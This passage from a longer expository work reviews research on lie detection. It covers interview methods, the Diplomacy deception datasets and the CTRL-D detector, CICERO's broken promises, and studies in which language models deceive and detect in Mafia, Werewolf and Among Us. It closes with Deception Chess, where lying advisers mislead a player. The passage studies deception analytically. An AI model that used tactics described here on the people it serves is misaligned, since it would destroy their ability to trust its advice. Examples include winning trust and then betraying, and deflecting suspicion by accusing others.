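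Kleinberg and colleagues tested how easily a liar could defeat the rule. They took 243 true stories about events in people's lives and 262 invented ones, and had the language model GPT-4-turbo rewrite the invented stories to seem true. When the rewrites were meant to fool human readers, people using the detailedness rule could no longer tell the two apart. When the rewrites were meant to fool a lie-detecting program, people's ratings of true and invented stories still differed, but only by about a third of a standard deviation, equivalent to an accuracy of 56% or 57%.

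Language models are a serious problem for judging written statements, such as insurance claims, because anyone can now use one to add convincing detail in seconds. A suspect in a live interview can't stop to consult a language model, but could rehearse with one beforehand. Checkable details are harder to fake safely, because an investigator can ask the colleague who supposedly saw the speaker at 2:10 to confirm the story.

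### Intentions and opinions

Interviewers can't check an intention directly, but they can check the preparations people often make for what they intend to do. A man who says he is travelling to a conference should have a ticket and be able to say when he booked his hotel and how he chose it. Interviewers can also apply the strategic use of evidence to preparations. If the police know that he bought bolt cutters yesterday, they can ask about his shopping before they mention the bolt cutters.

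Even without evidence, an interviewer can ask about the planning. In one study in the thesis *Detecting lies about past and future actions*, 120 mock suspects prepared for questions about their intentions, then also had to answer questions about how they had planned them. Liars found the planning questions harder to answer than truth-tellers did. They mostly tried to stick to their cover story, while truth-tellers mostly tried to be honest. The airport interview uses the same idea by asking questions that passengers could not have predicted. But a liar who finds a question difficult may still give an answer that sounds true, so this finding shows where to look for a difference, not how many liars an interviewer would catch. Like the airport interview, planning questions would probably work less well against an attacker whose trip has a genuine innocent purpose.

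Lies about opinions leave even less evidence to check. A government might want to know whether an employee really supports it, but the employee may never have told anyone otherwise. Leal, Vrij and colleagues describe an interview for such cases in *Assessing lying about opinions through extending the devil's advocate interview protocol*. The interviewer asks whether the person is for or against something, then asks for all their reasons, and finally asks them to play devil's advocate and give every reason against their view.

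People who believe what they say have usually thought more about the arguments for their view than about those against it, so they should be more eloquent and passionate when defending it than when playing devil's advocate. Liars who play devil's advocate are arguing for what they really think. They could easily give the better answer to that question, but doing so might expose them. Leal and colleagues therefore expect liars to keep their two answers similar, so the answers should differ less than those of truth-tellers.

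Their experiment, published in 2026, had 171 people give true or false opinions on issues such as Covid vaccination. Half first watched an actor argue eloquently for the opinion they were about to express. Watching the actor should help truth-tellers more, since it reminds them of arguments they already know, while liars have to listen to a case they reject. The results supported the predictions for eloquence and passion. The researchers also expected liars to give more predictable reasons, but the results did not support this in the same way.

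These differences are between group averages. They are useful for designing an interview, but they don't show how often an interviewer would be right about one person. Researchers also can't be as sure who is lying as they can in a mock theft, because they have to rely on what participants tell them about their own opinions. An honest person who has never thought much about a view could easily sound like a liar in this interview. Someone who used to hold the required opinion would know the arguments for it and could probably still make them sound heartfelt.

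## Lies between players of Diplomacy

Players of the board game Diplomacy spend much of their time telling each other what they plan to do, and then see each turn who followed through. Researchers have used the game to study lies that people chose to tell, sometimes over several weeks, to opponents they also needed as allies.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War. They fight over 34 places on the map called supply centres, and the first to capture 18 wins. Before each turn, the players negotiate in private, two at a time. They then write secret orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect at once. Each unit has a strength of 1, plus 1 for every other unit that supports it, and the stronger side wins the fight (Every, *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy*, 2025). Luck plays no part and the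 players start out evenly matched, so nobody gets far without support from other players, who can promise it and then not give it.

### How the players marked their lies

For *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded twelve games between members of the online Diplomacy community. Players used a chat program that required them to mark each message as truthful or a lie before it was sent. The receiver then marked whether they believed it. The researchers told players that lying meant saying something they knew to be false to try to deceive the listener, and asked them to mark a message as a lie if it mixed truth with lies. They collected 17,289 messages, about 5% of which were lies.

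The average player had played more than fifty games before. Each got at least $40 for finishing a game, with $24 for winning and $10 for telling the most lies that others believed. Nobody marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies, though the $10 prize could have tempted people to mark everything that way.

The senders' marks are unusually good ground truth, because only the sender knows whether they mean to keep a promise. Someone who honestly promises support and changes their mind an hour later has not lied, and the marks record that difference. The receivers' marks are less reliable. Having to judge every message probably made players more suspicious than usual, as it may in laboratory experiments. Players also interpreted the definition of a lie in their own ways. When Germany blamed a slow reply on "German things" such as brewing lager, Italy marked the joke as a lie and told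 Germany so, but added that it didn't seem meant to deceive.

### What the 88.3% measures

Peskov and colleagues set aside two games for testing, and by their own counts, the receivers suspected 42 of the 207 lies in those games, or 20%. They write that "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", but that figure fits the players' overall accuracy on all 2,475 messages, lies and truths together.

The number of false accusations follows from this. If the players judged 88.3% of 2,475 messages correctly, they made about 290 mistakes. Missed lies account for 165 of these, which leaves about 125 truthful messages that they took for lies:

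| | Receiver suspected a lie | Receiver believed the message |
|---|---|---|
| 207 lies | 42 | 165 |
| 2,268 truths | about 125 | about 2,143 |

The bottom row and the rates that depend on it are derived. The false-alarm rate is about 5.5%, balanced accuracy is 57%, and precision is about 25%, so about three out of four accusations were wrong.

Peskov and colleagues preferred to score the players by F1, a common measure in machine learning that combines precision with the hit rate:

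F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

F1 is high only if precision and hit rate are both high. A precision of about 25% and a hit rate of about 20% give an F1 of 22.5 out of 100, the score in the paper. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a precision of 0.252 and a hit rate of 0.203 for these players, so the reconstruction is almost certainly right.

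Someone who believed every message would have been right about 92% of the time, more often than the players were, but would have had an F1 of zero for catching no lies. Someone who called every message a lie would have had an F1 of about 15, because catching every lie partly makes up for a precision of 8%. The players' F1 of 22.5 should therefore be compared with 15, not zero.

The players accused people much less often than the judges in Bond and DePaulo's experiments, who called 39% of truthful statements lies. But the players' accusations were stronger evidence of lying, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, compared with 1.2 in the laboratory. Some of this difference comes from accusing only when the evidence seemed strong. The bell-curve model used for the polygraph can adjust for that. It puts the players' accuracy at about 65% on equal numbers of lies and truths, compared with 54%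 for the laboratory judges. This estimate is rough, because the model may not fit and all 207 lies came from at most 14 people.

Diplomacy players missed four out of five lies, though they should be better at detecting them than strangers watching a video. Players know the speaker's record, can see from the map what the speaker stands to gain, and can ask other players.

Lies were also more common in the two test games (8.4%) than in the dataset as a whole. If players suspected lies and true messages at the same rates when only 5% of messages were lies, precision would fall to about 16%. But those rates probably changed. In the nine games Peskov and colleagues used to train their software, 4.5% of messages were lies. At the test-game rates, players would have marked about 810 messages in those games as suspected lies, but they marked only 566. Missing marks may explain part of the gap, but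 players also seem to have been less suspicious in games with fewer lies. That would have spared some honest players from suspicion, though it may also have let more lies through.

### Which lies the receivers caught

Peskov and colleagues compared the players with a neural network that used each message, the earlier conversation and the difference between the two players' scores. The network caught 38 of the 207 lies and the players who received them caught 42, but they had only 10 in common. If they had caught lies independently of each other, they would have had about 8 in common, so the network and the players were mostly relying on different cues.

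Combining the players' judgments with the network's would therefore help. The players and the network were both right about 2,055 of the 2,475 messages. Someone who distrusted every message that either suspected would have caught 70 lies instead of 42, and made 223 false accusations instead of about 125. The hit rate would rise from 20% to 34%, while precision would barely change, at 24%.

The players and the network could both catch lies that went into specifics, such as "I might be able to support you to Munich". Half of the lies they both caught contain the word "support", although that is only about five messages. A specific offer is probably easier to judge because the receiver can check the map to see whether the move would make sense for the sender.

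Players could check a story with a third party, which helps to expose lies in the game much as it does in everyday life. One liar wrote, "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort." The receiver, who could ask Turkey about it, recognised the lie. The network, which had no access to conversations with other players, missed it.

Receivers tended to believe promises of a long alliance, lengthy apologies, and claims that another country had been spreading false information. They also believed many short, ordinary messages. The *Diplomacy* web page, where Peskov and colleagues published their data, reproduces a conversation in which Russia greets Turkey and proposes an alliance, then agrees to keep the Black Sea free of fleets. Russia marked both messages as lies and Turkey believed both, though a stranger reading them would have seen almost no sign of deception. Much later, Russia apologised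 for the betrayal.

Players sometimes believed an opponent who was known for lying. In one game, Italy had grown so strong that its four remaining opponents joined forces. Italy then told each of them privately that it would accept a five-way draw. They believed it despite Italy's record of deception, and Italy went on the attack and knocked out Austria. The opponents had reason to be careful, because the offer was just what they wanted to hear.

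### Offers that are too good to be true

Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector called CTRL-D that looks for such offers. It relies on CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play Diplomacy at a human level. CICERO includes a value model, which estimates how well each player will do if the players make particular moves. CTRL-D first translates a message into a proposal, made up of what the sender asks the receiver to do and what the sender promises in return. It then uses the value model to calculate three quantities.

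The *bait* is how much the receiver would gain by accepting the offer if the sender kept the promise. The *switch* is how much worse off the receiver would be, after accepting, if the sender broke the promise. The *edge* is how much a sender planning a betrayal would gain from the receiver's acceptance.

To write these as formulas, let R(x, y) be the receiver's expected reward when the receiver does x and the sender does y, and let S(x, y) be the sender's expected reward from the same moves:

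- bait = R(requested, promised) − R(planned, promised)
- switch = R(requested, promised) − R(requested, betrayal)
- edge = S(requested, betrayal) − S(planned, betrayal)

Here "planned" means what the receiver would have done without the offer. CTRL-D estimates this using a move that CICERO might choose in the receiver's position.

Wongkamjan and colleagues work through a case in which Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia and promises to stay put. Italy would otherwise have attacked Vienna. If Austria keeps its word, Italy gains 0.054 on the value model's scale (the bait). If Austria attacks Trieste instead, Italy ends up 0.102 worse off than it expected (the switch). A treacherous Austria gains 0.011 when Italy supports the army in Serbia instead of attacking Vienna (the edge). All three values are positive, so the offer is tempting for Italy but risky to accept, and Austria benefits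 from making it even if it is lying.

A motive to betray is evidence of a lie but not proof, because honest allies often have one too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player would gain from betrayal in 80% of dishonest offers and 40% of honest ones. The motive would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the probability of a lie from a base rate of 5% to only about 10%. In the 2013 experiment by Bond, Howard and colleagues, by contrast, incentives revealed perfectly who was lying. Diplomacy players often keep promises that they could gain by breaking, since they may need the same ally in the next game year.

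None of the three quantities quite measures the temptation to betray. The CTRL-D project page describes the edge as the deceiver's benefit from betrayal, but the sender betrays in both terms of the formula, and only the receiver's action differs. Measuring temptation would require comparing the sender's reward for breaking the promise with the reward for keeping it. A large edge shows something related, that the receiver's cooperation would be valuable to a traitor.

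To decide whether to accuse someone, CTRL-D passes these numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on messages from Peskov's games.

### Nineteen correct flags out of twenty

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from the same dataset, 80 of them lies. They also gave Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, the same task, along with the board state and CICERO's predictions of the sender's moves. In one version, they asked the model whether the sender was being deceptive. In the other, they counted a message as deceptive if at least half of the predicted moves conflicted with what the sender had said.

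| Judge | Precision | Hit rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95% | 24% | 38 |
| Llama, asked directly | 9.5% | 55% | 16 |
| Llama, comparing moves | 15% | 6.5% | 9 |
| Players in the two test games | 25% | 20% | 22.5 |

When asked directly, Llama flagged 45.5% of messages, including 412 truthful ones. Its precision was 9.5%, barely better than the 8% that flagging messages at random would have given. Its likelihood ratio was about 1.2, the same as for people judging strangers on video. One reason for this poor performance was that Llama treated any difference between a player's words and CICERO's prediction as a contradiction, although a Diplomacy player usually has several reasonable moves.

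CTRL-D caught slightly more of the lies than the players did, with far fewer false alarms. But its 95% precision comes from 20 flags, of which 19 were correct, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. The comparison with the players is also rough because they judged different messages. And since Wongkamjan and colleagues took their training and test messages from the same twelve games, CTRL-D may have benefited from learning how particular players wrote.

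The one false alarm shows the weakness of judging by motive. Germany advised Russia on a move, promised not to interfere, and kept the promise even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it.

CTRL-D missed 61 lies. In 41 of them it had no proposal to evaluate, and in the other 20 it had mistranslated the message. When Wongkamjan and colleagues corrected the translations by hand, it caught 24 lies instead of 19, which suggests that its reward calculations help. When they tested it only on messages that proposed specific moves, it caught 41% of the lies, and 87% of the messages it flagged were lies.

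Many lies in Diplomacy don't propose a move. In an earlier version of the paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies in the full dataset by keyword, and only 286 contained words such as "support", "attack" or "retreat". The others included false excuses, declarations of friendship and remarks like "I'm not sure yet. Lots to think about." CTRL-D can judge these lies only by their wording.

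Whether a hit rate of 24% is good enough depends on what a flag is for. Wongkamjan and colleagues want to create "friction", a warning that makes a player think before accepting an offer. CTRL-D flags about one message in fifty, so a player would have time to consider every warning. Llama flags nearly half of all messages, so players would soon ignore its warnings. But a message that CTRL-D doesn't flag is only slightly more likely to be honest than average. If 8% of all messages are lies, about 6% of the messages it doesn't flag are lies.

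### Broken promises in a larger dataset

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tried CTRL-D on 40,000 online games involving people and CICERO. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages, and human reviewers judged 73% of those flags correct. Llama's method of comparing moves had a precision of 28% on the same games. The direct question again produced too many flags to check.

The 73% is probably a better guide than the 95% to how CTRL-D would do with unfamiliar players, but it counts broken promises as lies. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the reviewers compared senders' promises with their later orders. A player who made an honest promise and then changed their mind would look like a liar. The reviewers also checked only messages that a detector had flagged, so the hit rate is unknown.

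CICERO's broken promises are especially hard to interpret. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) describes a study of 24 games between people and CICERO, in which researchers compared players' promises with their moves. CICERO won 20 of the games, but Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said its messages did not reflect what it was doing. A false promise from CICERO may therefore result from a failure to connect its words to its plans rather than an intention to deceive.

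The human players in that study were more deceptive than CICERO, and they lied to it more once they recognised it as an AI. The base rate of lies in Diplomacy therefore depends on both the speaker and the listener, and a precision measured in games between people might not hold when some players are machines.

When every player is a machine, researchers sometimes also use a language model to produce the ground truth. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), GPT-4o identified the promises AI players made and judged whether they broke them. In a reliability check on 50 messages, agreement among three judges was 84%, or 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But all three judges were GPT-4o with different randomness settings, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

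### Other attempts with language models

Larger language models have done better than Llama on Peskov's data. In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used 915 messages to or from the winner of one of the test games. GPT-3 picked out the lies, GPT-4 criticised its choices, and GPT-4 then used the criticism to make a final decision. Neither model saw the correct answers. The final F1 was about 30, compared with 25 for the players in that game and 32 for Peskov's neural network. GPT-4 alone scored about 22, so most of the benefit came from the criticism.

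Banerjee and colleagues also paid three expert Diplomacy players to write the criticism. GPT-4's F1 was 29% higher with its own criticism than with the best expert's. But the experts were reading other people's conversations, so they could not question anyone or draw on weeks of dealing with the liar. The experiment also covered only one game, so the result may depend on how that game's winner wrote.

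In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) trained a very small classifier on the wording of the messages and the state of the game. Their method treats the marked lies as certain and everything else as a mixture of truths and unmarked lies. This seems an odd choice for these data, because the senders marked their truthful messages too. The classifier scored 60 on macro F1, the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for truths, and the players scored 58. If the classifier did about as well as the players on truths, its F1 for lies was about 26, a small improvement on their 22.5.

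Lies are no easier to detect in games with fixed secret roles, such as Avalon. In *Looking Into The Past* (2026), Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha found that Gemini 2.0 Flash had a balanced accuracy of only about 52% on single messages from Avalon.

All of these language models are much weaker than the best ones in late 2026, so their scores may understate what a current model could do. A stronger model should at least translate proposals more accurately, although correcting the translations by hand helped CTRL-D catch only five more lies. Even a very strong model would struggle to classify a message like Russia's first greeting to Turkey, which an honest ally could just as easily have sent.

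## Accusations in Werewolf, Mafia and Among Us

Hidden-role games fix the number of deceivers in advance, whereas in Diplomacy anyone may lie at any time and nobody knows how often the others are doing it. Dimitry Davidoff invented one such game, Mafia, in 1986, and people also play it as Werewolf. A few players secretly belong to the mafia and know each other's roles. The others, called bystanders or villagers, know only their own. The mafia kill one player each night, and the next day the survivors discuss who the mafia might be and vote to eliminate somebody. The bystanders win by eliminating every mafia member, and the mafia win once they make up half of the survivors.

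Players know what share of the speakers are deceptive, but this doesn't tell them what share of statements are false. Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022) point out in *Putting the Con in Context* that deceptive players also say true things and honest players say false ones, so checking individual statements may not reveal anyone's role.

### What guessing would achieve

Suppose two of ten players are mafia. A bystander who votes at random for one of the other nine has a 2 in 9 chance (22%) of choosing a mafia member. If the group eliminates a bystander and the mafia kill another overnight, the chance rises to 2 in 7 (29%) the next day. After a second wrong vote and killing, it rises to 2 in 5 (40%), and a third wrong vote loses the game for the bystanders.

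If a random draw decided whom to eliminate each day, the bystanders would win about 22% of ten-player games that open with a day and 30% of those that open with a night. Opening with a night helps them because they get the same number of votes but have one fewer innocent player to eliminate by mistake. In nine-player games that open with a night, they would win only 16%.

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero recorded 44 text-only Mafia games among people recruited online, with 9.6 players on average and usually two mafia. The bystanders won about a third of the games, not much more than if players had been eliminated at random. But the mafia also vote and try to protect each other, so the bystanders need some skill even to match random elimination.

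### Reading the players' messages

An earlier study, *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues, 2020), also used text-based games. Mafia members spoke more than bystanders, even though the players the group eliminated tended to be talkative. A computer classifier told mafia from bystanders with 70.3% accuracy and outperformed the human players.

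Whether 70.3% accuracy is good depends on the mix of roles. In the 2022 games, 87 of the 421 players were mafia, so someone who called everybody a bystander would have been right 79% of the time. If the mix was similar in 2020, the classifier made more mistakes than someone who never accused anyone would have, though it may still have been much more useful.

In the 2022 study, Ibraheem and colleagues trained language models on 39 of the games and tested them on the other five, in which 10 of the 39 players who spoke were mafia. When the two best models accused the ten players they rated most suspicious, five of the accusations were right. Accuracy was 74%, the same as accusing nobody, but precision was 50%, compared with 26% for random accusations, and the likelihood ratio was about 2.9. These figures are rough because the test included only ten mafia members.

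Silence was a strong sign of innocence. Only three of the 72 players who never wrote a message (4%) were mafia, compared with 21% of all players. Mafia members who knew this could easily exploit it by staying silent.

Accusing others was a sign of being mafia, but an unreliable one. In five games that the researchers labelled by hand, mafia members named someone for elimination 1.3 times each on average, twice as often as bystanders. In one test game, however, a model gave a 98% probability that a player was mafia, when the player was a bystander who accused people a lot.

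For *The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018), Bob de Ruiter and George Kachergis collected a much larger set of more than 700 games from an internet forum. Their classifier used everything a player wrote in a game. It scored 0.68 on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for the polygraph. In the bell-curve model, that is equivalent to about 63% accuracy on equal numbers of honest and deceptive players. A whole game's messages therefore seem to help, but not nearly enough to identify the mafia reliably.

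### Votes, deaths and role claims

Players also have evidence that does not depend on anyone's manner or wording. In the basic game, whoever dies at night was not mafia. Votes are public, and many versions announce the role of each player who leaves the game. If the group eliminates someone who turns out to be mafia, the survivors can recall who defended that person.

In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) measured how much easier the mafia are to find as a game goes on. They gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of 28 human games and 35 games among copies of GPT-4o, cut off after each day, and asked it to name the two mafia members. They removed the announcements of eliminated players' roles, so the model had less information than real players do. The table shows how often it named at least one mafia member correctly. The last column gives the calculated rate for random guesses that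 exclude the night victims in a ten-player game.

| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games | Informed guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 62.5% | 52% |

Some of the improvement comes from the deaths, which alone would raise a guesser's accuracy from 38% to 52%. The rest presumably comes from the votes and the longer discussion. The last row is unreliable because only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games reached a fourth day. Kao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people because its mafia were harder to find overall (52%, against 59% in the human games), but with so few games, chance could easily produce that difference.

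A vote is useful evidence only if the judge decides beforehand what it would mean. Mafia members rarely vote against each other, so voting against a known mafia member should count in a player's favour. In one game, GPT-4-Turbo correctly named River as mafia but wrongly named Elliot too, even though Elliot had accused River and voted against him. In another explanation, it treated River's vote against a supposed partner as "strategic distancing". A judge who counts both protecting a partner and voting against one as signs of guilt can't use votes to clear anyone.

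Special roles add claims that the group can test. A Seer, called a detective or sheriff in some versions, secretly learns one player's role each night. If two people claim to be the only Seer, at least one is lying. If a self-declared Seer names a Werewolf and the group votes that player out, the group learns from the announced role whether the claim was true. If it was false, the villagers have lost an innocent player, but they know who lied. Costa and Vicente, in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduce the game to one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. Once the mafioso has killed a villager, the surviving villager faces two players who can both claim to be the detective, though only one is.

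Other hidden-role games produce stronger evidence. MIT's *bot can beat humans multiplayer hidden role games* describes Avalon, in which two of five players are spies and small teams go on missions that any spy on the team can secretly sabotage. If a two-player mission fails, an honest player on it knows that the other is a spy. An honest player who stayed behind can rule out only one of the six possible pairs of spies, the two others who stayed behind. If the remaining five pairs are equally likely, the chance that each mission member is a spy rises from 50% to 60%.

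*Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions* describes a similar game in which players voted secretly on a computer and publicly by raising their hands. The facilitator announced any mismatch, so the group could learn that somebody had deceived them without reading anyone's behaviour.

### Honest players with secrets

A Seer who speaks up becomes an obvious target for the Werewolves, so Seers have good reason to be evasive. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 games among language models. Each game had four Villagers, two Werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor, who can protect one player a night. After every statement, the speaker privately labelled it honest or deceptive, and the listeners rated how suspicious it was.

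By the end, the Villagers' average suspicion was 46.0% of the Werewolves, 51.7% of the Doctor and 53.7% of the Seer. They trusted the Werewolves more than the two honest players who could help them most. Werewolves won 70 games, Villagers won 10, and the other 20 had no winner.

Suspicion of the Seer averaged 57.2% before the Seer revealed what they knew and 48.5% afterwards. Doctors drew more suspicion when their protection failed (62.1%) than when it worked (54.3%), although a failed guess about the Werewolves' target is not a sign of guilt. The listeners seem to have mistaken secrecy or bad luck for deception, much as people mistake an honest suspect's nervousness for lying.

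Listeners were better at telling Werewolves from Villagers in longer games. Across all listeners, including the better-informed Seer, suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to 62%, while suspicion of Villagers stayed near 45%.

The statement-level results are harder to trust. Agarwal and colleagues write in their abstract that Werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, but in their results Werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements (76%) deceptive. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, so the label must cover a lot of ordinary caution. Listeners' accusations were right about 72% of the time, but random accusations would have been right about 69% of the time, because speakers labelled that share of all statements deceptive. On the Brier score, which measures errors in stated probabilities, listeners did slightly worse than someone who always answered 50%.

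### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

A game's result depends on both the deceivers' skill and the detectors'. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tried to separate the two in *Among Us* by giving language models one rating for playing as deceivers and another for playing against them. In their text version of the video game, five crewmates carry out tasks on a map while two impostors pretend to work and kill crewmates when they can. When someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the players hold three rounds of discussion and vote. The crewmates win by finishing the tasks or removing both impostors.

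The ratings use the Elo system from chess. An impostor with rating R, facing crewmates with an average rating of C, has an expected chance of winning of:

1 / (1 + 10^((C − R)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 times the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and this expectation. An impostor rated 100 points above the crewmates should win 64% of the time, so it gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a defeat. Crewmates have a separate "detection" rating.

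Across 2,054 games with 18 models that were popular in April 2025, reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the others. Their detection ratings were about the same as those of smaller, simpler models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI was improving deception more than detection.

The rating method could produce some of this gap. With two impostors against five crewmates, one excellent detector has less influence on the result than one excellent deceiver. Detection ratings would then bunch together even if the models differed as much at detecting as at deceiving. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without identifying anyone, and impostors can win by killing efficiently. A more direct measure of detection would be how often each crewmate voted for an impostor, compared with the 2 in 6 chance of doing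 so at random on the first vote.

### Does an accusation hurt the accused or the accuser?

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (September 2026), Yang, Wu and colleagues examined how a single accusation changes a listener's beliefs. They took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, all from Werewolf games among language models. They put 40 openly available models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, in the position of an innocent listener. Before reading a message, each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). Afterwards, it reported how far its belief had moved on a similar scale.

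The table shows the average shifts. Positive numbers mean more suspicion.

| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Accuser's real side | Shift about the accused | Shift about the accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Villager | +0.94 | −0.51 |
| Trusted | Wolf | +0.96 | −0.52 |
| Neutral | Villager | +0.71 | −0.57 |
| Neutral | Wolf | +0.53 | −0.40 |
| Distrusted | Villager | +0.33 | −0.56 |
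| Distrusted | Wolf | +0.14 | −0.14 |

On average, an accusation made the accused look worse and the accuser look better. Trusted wolves were as persuasive as trusted villagers. Listeners can't see anyone's real side, so once they trust a wolf, they have little reason to discount what it says. Yang and colleagues treat this equal persuasiveness as a weakness, but the mistake is the earlier decision to trust the wolf.

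The boost to the accuser is harder to justify. Accusing someone is evidence of innocence only if villagers do it more often than wolves. In the human games that Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero labelled, the mafia did it twice as often, so an accusation should have made the accuser look more suspicious. That comparison comes from five games, and language models may play differently. Still, it suggests that a wolf could gain trust just by accusing people.

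The larger models, those with at least 30 billion parameters, resisted better. When a wolf they already distrusted accused someone, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused (−0.12) and more suspicious of the wolf (+0.47). The experiment did not include the best models of late 2026, which may do better still.

### How much is a confident accusation worth?

If an accuser gives a well-calibrated probability, the other players can decide how much weight to put on the accusation. Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026), in *MafiaScope*, tested this in seven-player Mafia games among language models. After each public message, they privately asked every surviving agent what role it thought each of the other players had and how confident it was, from 0 to 100. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the questions would not affect the game.

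The results below cover judgements by non-mafia players who gave a confidence of 80 to 100.

| Games | Judgements | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, in Russian | 722 | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek, second set | 743 | 85.6% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8,714 | 86.5% | 49.0% |

The agents in the first row made 279 mistakes, but would have made about 75 if they had been well calibrated. A judgement had to name the exact role to count as correct, so some mistakes may have been harmless, such as taking a Doctor for an ordinary villager.

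The agents were cautious at first. In the opening round of the first set of games, they answered "Unknown" 91.6% of the time and identified the mafia in only 1.5% of judgements about mafia members. By round 2, they identified the mafia in 62.5% of those judgements. In 176 of 204 votes, agents chose the player they had just ranked most suspicious, so a confident mistake could easily get an innocent player voted out.

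*Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In 60 games, every listener judged whether each public statement was deceptive and stated their confidence. The table shows the precision of their accusations, which Mittal calls the "hit-rate", with the number of accusations in brackets.

| Stated confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
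| 50–70% | 24% (193) | 33% (46) | 39% (435) |
| 70–85% | 53% (578) | 50% (1,778) | 62% (3,767) |
| 85–95% | 97% (782) | 90% (2,282) | 94% (1,276) |
| Above 95% | 100% (911) | 99% (725) | none |

Mittal concludes that an accusation from GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek can be treated as ground truth if the model's stated confidence is above 95%. At lower confidence, all three models were badly overconfident. When GPT-4.1 stated 50–70% confidence, its accusations were right 24% of the time. Choosing statements at random would have been right about 34% of the time, because GPT-4.1's speakers labelled that share of their own statements deceptive. The stated confidence is still useful for ranking accusations, and someone who knew this record could read GPT-4.1's "60%" as about 25% and its "90%" as about 97%.

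High confidence was reliable in one study and not in the other, probably mainly because Karpov and colleagues asked for a player's exact role, while Mittal asked whether a statement was deceptive. Mittal's games also include a Jester, who wins by getting voted out and so tries to look like a Werewolf playing badly. Jesters and Werewolves both labelled nearly everything they said deceptive, so a listener who was sure that one of them was deceiving the group would be right without knowing which role the player had. A difference between models probably doesn't explain the results, because both studies used DeepSeek models.

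Telling the two roles apart is much harder. When DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished games and guessed the roles, it identified Jesters 25% of the time, no better than picking one of the four roles at random. It correctly identified 84% of Villagers. Players could therefore correctly suspect someone of deception and still vote for the wrong person. In 60–70% of GPT-4.1's games, at least one Werewolf voted on the first day for the Jester, whose elimination makes the Werewolves lose. In a version with randomly assigned roles, GPT-4.1's Villagers won 35% of games with a Jester and all 11 games without one.

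The two studies also used different ground truth. Karpov and colleagues checked answers against the roles the game had assigned. Mittal checked them against the speaker's own label, using the same model as speaker and listener. A GPT-4.1 listener was in effect predicting how another copy of GPT-4.1 would label its own statement, and two copies can agree because they have similar standards for what counts as deceptive. A human speaker or a different model might label the same statement differently.

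Mittal's listeners included Werewolves, who know their partner's role, while Karpov and colleagues counted only judgements by players outside the mafia. This can explain only part of the difference, because GPT-4.1's Werewolves made 219 statements, so their partners made at most 219 of the model's 911 accusations above 95%.

The *MafiaScope* figures are the better guide for a villager deciding how to vote, because the villager needs to know a player's role and has no inside information. If a language model with that record gives a 90% chance that a player is mafia, the villager should treat the chance as closer to 60% and look for a vote, a death or a role claim that supports the accusation.

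## Choosing between honest and dishonest advisers

Werewolf players understand the game well enough to follow an argument about it, but people who need advice often don't understand the subject that well. An investor may have to choose between two experts who disagree about something the investor doesn't understand, and one of the experts may be lying. Some AI researchers expect people to face the same problem when they ask for advice from machines that know more than they do.

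### Deception Chess

Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, turned this problem into a chess game, following a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win. Three advisers, all meant to be stronger than the opponent, discuss the moves with the player in a text chat. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which is which.

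*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player called Alex beat a chess program. He focused more on judging the moves than on working out which advisers were lying. When all three advisers agreed on a move, he took that as a strong sign that it was good, which was sensible because one of them was honest. Agreement between only two means much less, since they could be the two liars.

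But Alex was 70% confident that the honest adviser was aphyer, who was one of the liars. Aphyer had planned to win Alex's trust with good advice and betray him later, but the program played so badly that the game ended first. At one point Zane, the honest adviser, recommended a queen move. Aphyer also thought it was the best move, but talked Alex out of it by inventing a worry that the queen could get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the queen really could have been trapped.

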